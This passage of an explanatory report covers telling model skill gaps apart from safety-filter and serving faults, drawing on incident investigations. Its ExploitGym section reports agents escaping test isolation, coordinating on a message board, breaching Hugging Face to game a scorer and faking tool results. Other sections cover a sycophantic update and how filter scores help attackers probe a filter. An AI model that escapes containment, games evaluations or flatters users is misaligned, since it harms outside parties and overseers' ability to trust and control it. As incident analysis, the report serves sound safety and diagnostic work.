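The score with fallback is the useful one for a hospital choosing a product, provided that the test questions trigger the filter about as often as the nurses' questions do. It is the wrong score for judging whether the main model knows enough. For that, the tester should report the share of questions each model answered and score each model's answers separately.

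### Defects that leave no error message

Some requests go wrong on the way to the model. Many companies send their traffic through a gateway, a service that connects one application to several model providers. Pandey and Singh (2026) catalogue faults in these gateways in *Failure Atlas*. They call a fault silent if the request appears to succeed and passes every standard health check, but its content is damaged.

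Pandey and Singh searched the public bug trackers of three gateways, LiteLLM, Portkey and OpenRouter, and found dozens of candidate reports for their catalogue. To be included, a report had to be specific, link to a lasting primary source and have a fully explained mechanism. Three reports qualified, all from LiteLLM. Pandey and Singh added two faults from their own stress tests, making five in all.

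| Fault | Source | Silent? |
|---|---|---|
| A health check blocks all other requests | LiteLLM report | No |
| A counter never resets, so the gateway rejects new requests | LiteLLM report | No |
| Clients all retry at the same moment and overload the provider | Stress test | No |
| Parallel tool calls merge into one | LiteLLM report | Yes |
| Simultaneous conversations overwrite each other | Stress test | Yes |

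Two of the five faults (40%) are silent. This is weak evidence of how common silent faults are, because people report the failures they notice. Pandey and Singh make the same point, and the true share could well be higher. Their claim that silent faults are the most severe is less convincing. They judge severity almost entirely by how hard a fault is to detect, which makes the claim nearly true by definition. The retry fault brought down their whole system even though it was easy to see.

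In the last fault in the table, the gateway kept all conversation histories in one shared store. Nearly all conversations stayed coherent when five ran at once, but only about 28% did when 100 ran at once, because requests included pieces of other conversations and were missing turns of their own. Every request was still reported as successful. Pandey and Singh noticed the fault only because they were measuring whether answers fitted the earlier conversation. It arose in their own test software with a simulated provider, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial gateways.

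The hospital would struggle to tell this fault from a skill gap. Suppose two nurses use the assistant at once, one for a 3 kg newborn and the other for a 12 kg toddler, and the gateway mixes up the weights. For a drug dosed at 5 mg per kilogram, the assistant tells the first nurse 60 mg instead of 15 mg. The model's arithmetic is correct, but it used the wrong child's weight. If an engineer repeats the request later, when no one else is using the system, the answer will be right.

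The merged tool calls also mislead investigators about the cause. A model can request several tools at once, and each request should have its own number to keep it separate. The gateway numbered every request zero, so the receiving software joined their contents into one unreadable string. The error appeared only on the next turn, when the software sent the damaged conversation back, and at first it looked like a network problem.

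Pandey and Singh also give substituting a cheaper model as an example of a silent fault, but they have no entry for it. Their category for faults in model behaviour is empty because no report met their standard of proof. The Codex switch would nearly fit that category, but OpenAI made it on purpose and the response log recorded it.

### Testing a service from outside

A customer without logs can still test whether the model behind a service has changed. The customer saves answers to a fixed set of prompts while the service is working normally, sends the same prompts again later, and compares the two batches. A simple way to compare them is a permutation test, in which the customer pools all the answers, splits them at random into two groups thousands of times, and counts how many random splits differ at least as much as the real batches do. If fewer than 5% do, chance is an unlikely explanation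 for the difference.

The number of answers needed to detect the change depends on how different the models are. The table gives approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detection and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

| What the tester measures | Before | After | Answers needed from each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the model gives one particular answer | 60% | 30% | 42 |
| Accuracy, with a weaker model answering everything | 90% | 80% | 200 |
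| Accuracy, with a slightly weaker model answering everything | 90% | 85% | 690 |
| Accuracy, with the weaker model answering one request in ten | 90% | 89% | 14,800 |

Accuracy is an inefficient way to detect a change of model because two good models agree on most questions. Open-ended prompts usually work better. If the old model names the same city 60% of the time when asked to pick one, and the new model names it only 30% of the time, 42 answers from each are enough to tell them apart. The difference doesn't matter in practice, but it can reveal a change long before the customer has collected enough mistakes to detect it.

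Regular testing needs a stricter threshold. A customer who tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. Lowering the level to 0.1% reduces this to about one every 20 years, but raises the number of answers needed from 42 to about 92.

The choice of prompts matters even more when the cause is a filter. Any prompt can reveal the switch if a provider reroutes whole accounts, but if it reroutes single requests, harmless prompts will always go to the main model and show no change, however many requests the filter diverts. The tester would have to send prompts that resemble the flagged ones. With checks like OpenAI's, sending enough of those could get the tester's own account restricted, and the tester would then be detecting a change that the test had caused.

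A detected change also has many possible explanations, and the most ordinary is an update. OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025) announced that the version behind the name GPT-5-Codex would be "regularly updated". Some providers offer snapshots, fixed versions with their own names, but OpenAI's developer page *GPT-5.3-Codex* lists only the undated name. The developer who checked the log in February could therefore identify the exact version of the fallback model but not of the model they had requested. For OpenAI's cyber models, the model behind a name can change and depends on the customer's approved access, so two customers could use the same name and get different models.

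The provider may also have kept the same model but changed its instructions, compressed it, or reduced how long it reasons before answering. Customers can easily check some of these explanations if they keep the right records. OpenAI has since added the service tier and reasoning effort level to the data that Codex can export, so a customer who saves both can rule out a change in either.

Public announcements rarely show whether a failure came from the model's capabilities or its safety layer. OpenAI's *Some users may encounter issues with GPT-5.4-C model in Codex* (2026), an incident notice from April, reports degraded performance and a fix but gives no cause. The availability figures on the same site combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so a fault that affects one model for a few customers would barely change them.

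An explicit error makes a statistical test unnecessary, but its cause may be just as unclear. In *Temporary issue or best available model has been actually downgraded for free* (2026), users reported in March that Codex had started rejecting two newer models as "not supported" with their type of account. They knew immediately which models they had lost, but couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy or made a mistake.

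### A minimum record for each request

To isolate the fault, the operator needs a record made when the system handled the request. Six items in that record are enough for most of the cases in this section.

| What to record | Faults it separates | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The draft before filtering | A filter false alarm from over-refusal, and a fault in the draft from damage done later | Whether the model recognised a harm |
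| The filter's score and threshold | A filter miss from software that ignored the filter's verdict | Whether the score was right |
| The model requested and the model that answered | A skill gap in the main model from one in the fallback | Why the switch happened |
| The stop reason | A filter's block from an answer that hit a length limit or lost its connection | Whether the block was justified |
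| The versions of the instructions and the filter | A change in the system from a change in its users | Which of two simultaneous changes mattered |
| Any truncation of the context, meaning the text the model received | A skill gap from a serving defect that removed information | Whether the missing text would have changed the answer |

The items are most useful in combination. Suppose a nurse asks about a dose and gets a wrong answer, and the record shows that a fallback model answered because the filter scored the question 0.83, above the threshold of 0.80. The version history shows that the supplier lowered the threshold from 0.90 the day before. Under the old threshold, the main model would have received the question. The operator should ask the supplier about the new threshold and, separately, stop sending dosing questions to a fallback model that can't answer them.

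If the filter blocks a request before the model sees it, the log should state that the model wrote no draft, since an empty field could also mean that logging failed. If the system sends answers word by word, the log should include both what the model wrote and what the user received. The application, gateway and model records should share a request number. When a customer disputes a block, OpenAI's support staff ask for that number, the exact message and the time, so a hospital that doesn't save these will find it hard to appeal.

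Agents that take actions need a longer record. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, recommend storing the evidence behind each action, the system's uncertainty at the time and the policy rule that authorised it. The paper is a perspective piece with no new data, but recording the rule would fill a gap. If the assistant orders a drug that it shouldn't have, the record would show whether a rule wrongly allowed the order or no rule was applied. It wouldn't catch a forged approval like the one in the planted-fault experiments, because faulty software can write false entries.

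None of the six items shows whether the model failed to recognise harm or recognised it but failed to refuse, so a supplier that runs a probe on the model should add the probe's score to the record.

### Privacy, zero retention and attackers

The obstacle to storing the text of requests and answers is that it contains sensitive information. Nurses' questions include details about patients, and the drafts that the filter blocked include the answers that the hospital didn't want anyone to have. The storage itself is cheap, since 100,000 requests a month come to 1.2 gigabytes if each request and its answer take up 12 kilobytes.

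Most of the record contains no free text, so the operator can keep scores, model names, stop reasons and version numbers for every request and save the full text for only a few. In the earlier worked example, the filter blocked 2,780 of 100,000 requests. Saving the text of all the blocked requests and a random 1% of the rest would cover about 3,750 requests, less than 4% of traffic.

But that sample would contain only about 2 of the 200 harmful answers that got past the filter, which is far too few for studying misses, although the sample is large enough for studying false alarms. One compromise is to keep all the text for two weeks, so that staff can trace a complaint, and then delete everything outside the sample.

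Operators can check for truncation without storing any text for long. The application computes a fingerprint of each message, a short code that changes if the message changes, and the server that runs the model does the same with what it receives. If the codes differ, the message changed on the way, and if one is missing, the gateway dropped a turn. Short questions are easy to guess, and anyone could compute the fingerprint of a guess to confirm it, so the fingerprints should also depend on a secret key.

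Some customers have zero-data-retention contracts, under which the provider doesn't keep their requests and answers. This protects a hospital's patients, but if the hospital complains about an answer a week later, the provider can't look up the draft that its filter discarded. The hospital can save what it sent and received, but it never had the draft or the filter's score. It should therefore ask the provider to return the scores and version numbers with each answer, or find out whether the contract lets the provider keep them without the text.

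For customers with zero retention, OpenAI checks individual requests as well as accumulated activity, presumably because it can't review the traffic later. As a result, an error may arrive in the middle of an answer. Software that doesn't look for the error code would show the nurse only part of the answer, and her complaint would read like a report of a serving defect.

The remaining concern is that information about the filter also helps people who want to get past it. If the poisoner can see that a request scored 0.83 against a threshold of 0.80, they can make small changes in wording to find out which words matter. They can learn something from a plain refusal, but much more from a score. The separate refusal message suggested earlier, which lets the operator count the filter's blocks, has a milder form of the same drawback, because the poisoner can use it to work out which part of the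 system to target.

The operator can avoid most of this by recording the cause in the log and showing users a general message. The nurse then gets less information too. She needs to know that another model answered, because that affects how much she should trust the dose, but she doesn't need the filter's score. A poisoner would learn little from a notice that names the fallback model, beyond the fact that the filter reacted.

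Under OpenAI's rules for GPT-5.6, further risky-looking requests can extend the period in which every request from the account gets an extra check. The rule is a sensible obstacle to repeated attempts, but it also affects legitimate users who reword a question and try again after a false alarm. In the hospital's log, a nurse who asks about a lethal dose five times in slightly different words would look much like someone testing the filter.

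## What incident investigations established

When an AI product fails in public, its developer sometimes publishes an investigation. These accounts show which records engineers used to choose between possible causes, and how much they could establish from them. The strength of the evidence varies widely. Anthropic reproduced one of its faults in a short piece of code, while OpenAI gave what it called an "early assessment" of why an update had made its model behave badly.

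### Three serving defects at Anthropic, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these complaints were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. By late August they had become more frequent and persistent, and the company opened an investigation.

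Engineers investigating complaints about Anthropic's model found three serving defects that overlapped in time. Some users had suspected that Anthropic was weakening the model on purpose to save computing power. It was also possible that the company had changed the model by accident, that the servers were degrading the output of an unchanged model, or that nothing had changed and complaints were prompting more complaints.

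| Defect | Began | What users received | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouting | 5 August | Worse answers, from servers set up for very long inputs | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Corrupted output | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, obvious errors in code | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, with no rate given |
| Faulty token selection | 25–26 August | Text from which the likeliest next token had sometimes disappeared | Haiku 3.5 confirmed, Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 suspected |

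The misrouting produced contradictory complaints. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more of them to the wrong servers. Routing was "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server tended to stay there for follow-up questions. Some people therefore got a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low fault rate can affect that many users. If 0.8% of requests go wrong independently, someone who sends 45 requests has a 30% chance of hitting the fault at least once.

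The token-selection defect was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the more likely candidates. Anthropic's model calculated these probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, converted some steps to 32-bit numbers. As a result, two steps could identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In August 2025 they fixed what they believed was the root cause and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely tokens. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations.

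Whether this bug appeared depended on things that should have been irrelevant, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. An engineer who used debugging tools to replay a request that had produced a bad answer might have seen a good one and blamed the original failure on chance.

The evidence is strongest for the compiler bug, because the engineers wrote a short program that triggered it on Anthropic's specialised chips and gave correct results on ordinary processors. The program contained no language model, so neither a skill gap nor safety training could explain the error. The stray characters in the corrupted output also pointed to a serving defect. Misrouting left no such sign in the text, and the evidence for it was the record of which servers had handled which requests.

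In principle, Anthropic's customers could also have separated these causes by comparing its service with Amazon's and Google's, which offered the same models. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two defects did not occur on either. If Anthropic had retrained or replaced the model everywhere, answers would have got worse on all three services. A customer who sent the same questions to each and got worse answers mainly from Anthropic's own service would have had good reason to suspect the servers.

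Anthropic's own evaluations missed the problem. The company says this was partly because Claude can recover from isolated mistakes, and that it also relied too heavily on noisy tests. The problem is also harder to detect when only a small share of requests is misrouted. Suppose a healthy server answers 90% of test questions correctly and a wrong server answers 70%. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, average accuracy falls by 0.16 points, and a tester would need more than 550,000 answers from each period for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. With 16% misrouted, accuracy falls by 3.2 points and about 1,600 answers from each period are enough. An evaluation that runs only on healthy servers cannot detect misrouting, however large the evaluation is, so Anthropic decided to run its quality tests continuously on the systems that serve customers.

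Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic limits how and when its engineers can read conversations, especially those users haven't submitted as feedback, so the engineers couldn't freely examine the bad answers they needed to reproduce the bugs. They had to rely more on the cases users reported, which helped them isolate the faults but may not have been typical.

Parts of the conclusion remain unproven. The engineers never reproduced the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4 and reversed the change there only as a precaution. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public log of the incident, listed Opus 3 as affected on 12 September, but in the later post-mortem Anthropic said only that the bug could have affected it. Anthropic also claims that infrastructure bugs alone caused the problems users reported, but it hasn't published how many complaints matched each bug. Its denial that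 it deliberately weakened the models fits the evidence well, but outsiders can't check it, because a company could have serving bugs and also weaken its models to save computing power.

Similar complaints returned in 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced them to three unrelated changes made to Claude Code in March and April. Each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so symptoms again varied widely between users. One change concerned reasoning effort, the amount of reasoning a model does before it answers. The model's weights and the API had not changed, so anyone who compared the API with Claude Code could have narrowed the cause to the product around the model.

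### OpenAI's flattering update, April and May 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear to the company. It changed the system instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

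The quick restoration is good evidence that the update caused the behaviour. It doesn't show which part was responsible, because OpenAI had combined several changes. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data among them. The training used several reward signals to score the model's responses for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like them. The update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

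*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation, which was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In its longer account, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It believes the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It adds that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a broad effect.

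Changes that look harmless separately could do this together. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 10 points and a flattering one 6, while the newer signals give them 5 and 9. Training favours the honest answer as long as the main signal has more than half the weight. If each of three changes moves 20% of the total weight to the newer signals, any one of them leaves the main signal with 80%, and the honest answer still scores higher. All three leave it with 40%, and the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.8 points to 7, so a developer who tested each change alone would have approved all three.

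The thumbs-up and thumbs-down data is a plausible but unproven cause of the sycophancy. To test this explanation, OpenAI would have to train versions of the model with different combinations of the changes and measure sycophancy in each. Three changes make eight combinations, and the update contained more than three changes. OpenAI's post includes no such comparison, and its release process had no sycophancy test at the time of the launch.

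The update generally did well in offline evaluations, which run on fixed sets of questions, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched it. OpenAI later called that decision wrong.

The user trial was a poor check on this fault. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had also added as a training reward. If flattery earns a thumbs-up, it raises both the model's reward in training and its score in the trial. The trial can then miss the fault that training encouraged, much as an AI judge can miss the same harmful drafts as a filter. The experts disagreed with the trial's result because they were judging something other than whether users were pleased.

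OpenAI says that changing the instructions reduced much of the harm before the old model was restored, though it publishes no measurements of this effect. If that claim is right, the updated model could still answer without flattery, and a missing skill is an unlikely explanation. OpenAI's written policy for model behaviour discourages sycophancy, so the failure belongs to the safety layer as defined here, although the company's safety tests at the time mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. The account does not show whether the model recognised that encouraging someone's impulsive plan could hurt them.

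### Long conversations and the Raine case, August 2025

OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations. In its example, the model correctly gives a suicide hotline number when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

In its post, OpenAI attributes safety failures in long conversations to the model, writing that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It separately describes a fault in its filters, which sometimes let through content they should have blocked because a classifier underestimated how serious it was. OpenAI doesn't connect either fault to a particular person's conversation. It also gives no failure rates for short and long conversations, so readers can't tell how much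 a conversation's length affects safety.

A model's training doesn't normally "degrade" during a conversation, because the weights stay fixed and only the text in front of the model changes. The early mention of suicide may have dropped out of that text, or it may still be there but have less influence than a hundred later messages. The model may also fail to detect the danger because it is spread across many messages, none of which looks alarming by itself. Or the model may detect the danger and go along with the user anyway.

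Replaying saved conversations could separate some of these causes. A tester could send the final message alone, then after the original earlier messages, and then after an equally long conversation about cooking. If only the original conversation leads to an unsafe answer, its content matters. If the cooking conversation also leads to one but the message alone does not, length is enough to cause the failure. Restating the early warning sign near the end, without changing the overall length, would test whether the model had lost track of it.

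OpenAI later tested short safety summaries that supply context from earlier in sensitive conversations. It reports that safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases involving suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases involving harm to others. That suggests some failures occurred because the model wasn't using information about the risk. But a summary about danger may also make a model more cautious in general, and testing for this would require a control summary of similar length with no relevant warning. OpenAI did check ordinary conversations, where users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries.

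An earlier update is less useful for diagnosis. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* claims a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fell short of the company's desired behaviour. OpenAI had retrained the model, added reminders to take breaks and rerouted some sensitive conversations to safer models. The combination may well have helped users, but an overall figure can't show which fault each measure repaired.

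OpenAI published the August 2025 post while facing a lawsuit, Raine v. OpenAI, over the suicide of a teenager, Adam Raine. The suit alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged messages for self-harm and that the company did not intervene. *OpenAI admits ChatGPT safeguards fail during extended conversations*, a web article, presents this as fact. OpenAI's post doesn't confirm it, and the company's general admission that safeguards can fail in long conversations doesn't establish what happened in Raine's.

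If the allegation is true, its meaning depends on what the system flagged. A classifier can correctly flag a distressed message even when the model replies to it safely.

| What the records might show | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| High score on the user's message, safe reply | The classifier worked, and the dispute is about whether a person should have stepped in |
| High score on a harmful reply, which the user still received | The software or the blocking policy failed to act on the score |
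| Low score on a harmful reply | A filter miss |

OpenAI's post says that its classifiers automatically block replies that go against the model's safety training. It describes human review for users who plan to harm others but no equivalent for self-harm, and says the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for privacy. The system may therefore have been working as designed when it raised a flag and no human intervened. If so, improving the design would require a new policy rather than a better classifier.

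*After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people”*, a repost of a news article, gives another count from the lawsuit, 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam made. The fault can't be identified from this total either, because it could include hotline referrals, attempts to dissuade him and harmful replies. To find the fault, someone would have to read the messages in order and match each one with the classifier's score and the action that followed.

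The court process may produce those records. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* reports that a court has coordinated a number of mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single California proceeding. This coordination affects how the courts will handle the cases but doesn't establish whether the claims are true. The alleged flags can't be used as evidence of a filter miss until someone establishes what the classifier scored and what it was supposed to trigger.

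### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments without public internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an improvised message board. About 700 took part in an attack that compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

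Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how matching records identified the source. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. The attribution is solid because each company reached this evidence separately, but explaining why the agents did it is much harder.

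#### The missing safeguards

OpenAI had switched off its production filters for the test to measure the models' full ability, so this was not a filter failure. The agents also lacked the system instructions used in OpenAI's products and the "auto-review" system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen.

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to compromise computer systems outside its task. Using production instructions and the software that normally runs OpenAI's agents could reduce this tendency to less than 1% of its previous level. OpenAI also ran auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

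These results make it plausible that normal safeguards would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI calls them preliminary. It changed the instructions and the software together, so the test can't show which change mattered. OpenAI doesn't name the model it tested, and by 25 July it had shut down the model chiefly responsible for the attack. If the test used a different model, a large effect there might not carry over to the one responsible.

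Two people from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR thought the filters would probably have blocked many of the actions, but its agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from the investigation, so the report doesn't settle the question.

#### The models' conduct

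Missing safeguards can explain why nothing stopped an action, but not why an agent attempted it. METR could look for the reasons in the agents' written reasoning (chain of thought). It had about 1,300 records of individual runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. Agents joined the attack while acknowledging in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. This suggests something closer to a failure to refuse harm than a failure to recognise it.

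The benchmark gave the agents a strong reason to look for a way around it. In OpenAI's internal tests, no model has produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks. These make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as a solved one to come up there. The benchmark's authors estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. That is higher than the 22% of tasks that remain unsolved, so the estimate may be too pessimistic, or models may have got some correct answers by unintended routes.

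A mistaken belief about the automatic scorer made matters worse. Within hours, agents had worked out answers that the scorer would have accepted. But they had read the benchmark's paper and wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they had found each answer. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on agents looking for the solutions themselves. In both accounts the agents were trying to cheat, but METR's also explains why they kept going once they had answers that would pass.

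OpenAI traces the tendency to training. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a software library found a way to copy the hidden original and was rewarded for it. Reviews of past reasoning showed that attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. Agents also exchanged improvised messages during training. The overall rate stayed fairly flat, but serious cases rose sharply.

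That history makes a training cause credible, but the evidence is a trend within a run. A direct test would be to train the same model without rewarding such behaviour and see whether it still joined the board. METR didn't examine the training records, and it couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. About 95% of the agents involved ran on that model, which OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. The behaviour therefore wasn't limited to one experimental model, but the incident is weak evidence of how often Sol would do this with its usual safeguards.

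#### Containment and the warnings

The agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a shared service that supplied software packages. OpenAI's staff had several chances to notice the danger before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and forbidden internet access | OpenAI's report describes no halt |
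| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that someone had taken administrator control of the shared service | Staff rebuilt the service and restarted the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | Unusual account activity in OpenAI's own systems | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

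Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The June alert is the most instructive. The monitoring tool detected a problem, and responders traced it to the right evaluation and linked it to the message board. The failure came afterwards, when staff judged the run safe to continue. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand what the communication between agents meant.

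OpenAI says that a monitor it has since deployed to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, the monitor's developers designed and tuned it after learning what the agents had done, which usually makes detection look easier than it would have been. The alert would also have helped only if the team had acted on it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause flagged activity if they can't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes.

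#### Human failure or model failure

Some commentators saw the incident mainly as a failure by people. In Scientific American, apparently before the August reports came out, one researcher said OpenAI should have cut its test environment off from the rest of the world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of its setup. Another said the environment seemed poorly isolated and monitored. In *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport also emphasises OpenAI's carelessness more than the idea of a rogue machine.

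The later evidence supports much of this criticism. Better isolation would have stopped the attack whatever the agents were trying to do, and staff had about two weeks to act between the June alert and the breach. The models' conduct also mattered, because agents with the same opportunity could have reported that their tasks were impossible. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI concluded that alignment, the training meant to make models act as intended, had failed as much as security had.

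The incident required two failures, one in the agents' conduct and one in the containment, as when a harmful answer gets past a filter. People also chose the training rewards and included the impossible tasks, so classifying the cause as "human or model" is a poor guide to repairs. Stronger isolation would protect outsiders during the next test, and retraining would reduce attempts where isolation is weaker. Restoring the filters would prevent the test from measuring full ability, but staff could keep a monitor that alerts them without interfering with the agents' answers.

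The independent evidence has limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI restricted the outside review to 7–13 July. METR gives the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, although almost everything it read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could remove confidential information from METR's report, but METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

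METR's three-person team spent six days on site and had far more text than it could read, so it delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the team didn't notice for some time, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. About 7% of the records also contained tool results that the agents had faked, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The main sequence of events is well supported because messages, individual runs and Hugging Face's records agree. Claims about what particular agents were trying to achieve are less well supported.

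### A hiking route near Vancouver, autumn 2026

According to an unconfirmed story from autumn 2026, a hiker near Vancouver followed a route that Claude had invented. Even if the story is accurate, those facts aren't enough to tell whether the fault was a capability failure or a safety-layer failure.

An invented hiking route suggests a skill gap, where the model didn't know the terrain and wrote something plausible. But a search tool might have returned a bad page, or the model might have lost part of the conversation and combined two real trails. A missing warning would be a separate failure, though both could occur in the same answer. A model can't know every path, but safety training or the operator's instructions could get it to tell hikers to check a current map before relying on its directions.

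The full conversation would show whether Claude gave a warning and whether the hiker had asked for a real route, a rough idea or something off the usual trails. An investigator would also need the model version, the system instructions and any search results. With those, they could ask the same model in a fresh conversation whether the route exists. If it repeatedly described the same false trail, a capability failure would be likely. If it answered that no such trail existed, the investigator should look for what differed in the original conversation.

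To investigate the missing warning, the developer would need a separate test of whether Claude usually warned people about remote hikes. If it did, something in this request or its context may have suppressed the warning. If it never warned anyone, the developer would have to decide whether its policy required a warning at all. A news story that reports only the false route and the rescue doesn't include enough information to determine whether the warning was suppressed or whether the policy required one.

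## What surveys and incident records show about causes

Few AI failures get as much scrutiny as the Hugging Face breach, and nobody seems to have measured how often anyone learns a failure's cause. The available evidence is indirect and comes from engineers' accounts of monitoring, public incident databases and companies' filings for investors.

### What people who monitor these systems find hard

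Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic and practitioner writing about live machine-learning systems, including language models and older predictive models, in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*. They searched four academic databases, a preprint server and the first 200 Google results, and found 7,186 items, or 6,860 without duplicates. They narrowed these to 314 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 60 by reading the full texts, and added 34 more by following citations.

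The final 94 sources consist of 37 academic works and 57 others, 39 of which are websites for monitoring tools. Each source had to involve real deployment or practitioners' experience, so a good benchmark result alone wasn't enough.

Isolating the root cause across a system's components was the most frequently reported of 19 challenges, appearing in 31 sources, about a third of the total. Unclear responsibilities and missing skills came next, with 30. The difference of one source means little, especially as two authors split data extraction evenly for most of the sources.

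These counts measure how many sources mention a problem, not how often engineers fail to find a cause. Companies that sell monitoring tools have a commercial reason to describe monitoring as difficult, but practitioners seem to have more complaints per source than vendors. Eight interview studies mentioned 44 challenges, or 5.5 each, while the 39 tool websites mentioned 63, or 1.6 each.

Few of the tools and methods help isolate causes. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, inference (running the model), agents, serving infrastructure and the application. No source covers all five, and only eight cover four. Of the 78 sources that present a tool or method, 45 include no formal evaluation, and only nine report a formal evaluation in live production.

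Monitoring all five layers might still not separate capability failures from safety-layer failures, because the review puts both the correctness of a model's answers and their compliance with policy in the inference layer. A hospital could monitor that layer closely and still not learn whether the model or the filter had refused the nurse.

Naveed and colleagues recommend giving each request an identifier that follows it through every layer. They also want researchers to test monitors with planted faults, including several at once, and to score whether the monitor finds the component where the trouble began.

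### How the AI Incident Database codes causes

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harms and near harms in which an AI system may have played a part. Of the several coding schemes it hosts, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) is the most concerned with technical causes. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) describes how GMF works.

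An annotator first identifies the system's goal, such as translation, which is nearly always clear from the news reports. The annotator then infers the likely technology from what systems with the same goal used in earlier incidents. Finally, the annotator infers the technical failures from those incidents and expert knowledge. Each label comes with a supporting passage, an explanation and a mark of "known" or "potential".

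This is a sensible way to form a hypothesis when information is scarce, but it means the labels aren't independent. If early annotators were too quick to blame translation errors on biased data, later annotators would see those labels and might repeat the mistake.

According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, "known" means that a failure almost certainly contributed to the incident, and "potential" means that it probably did. Both marks record the annotator's confidence, so a failure can be marked "known" without confirmation from the developer or an investigator.

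Pittaras and McGregor reported figures for the first 41 incidents. On average, each had 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical failures, and annotators marked 48.68% of all labels as known. They don't give a separate figure for failures, but if every goal was known, only about 39% of the method and failure labels were. With nearly four failures per incident, the scheme tends to produce a list of contributing causes rather than a single fault to repair.

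By 2024, annotators had applied the scheme to 188 of more than 750 incidents. The database now lists the five most common failures under each mark.

| Technical failure | Incidents marked "known" | Incidents marked "potential" |
|---|---|---|
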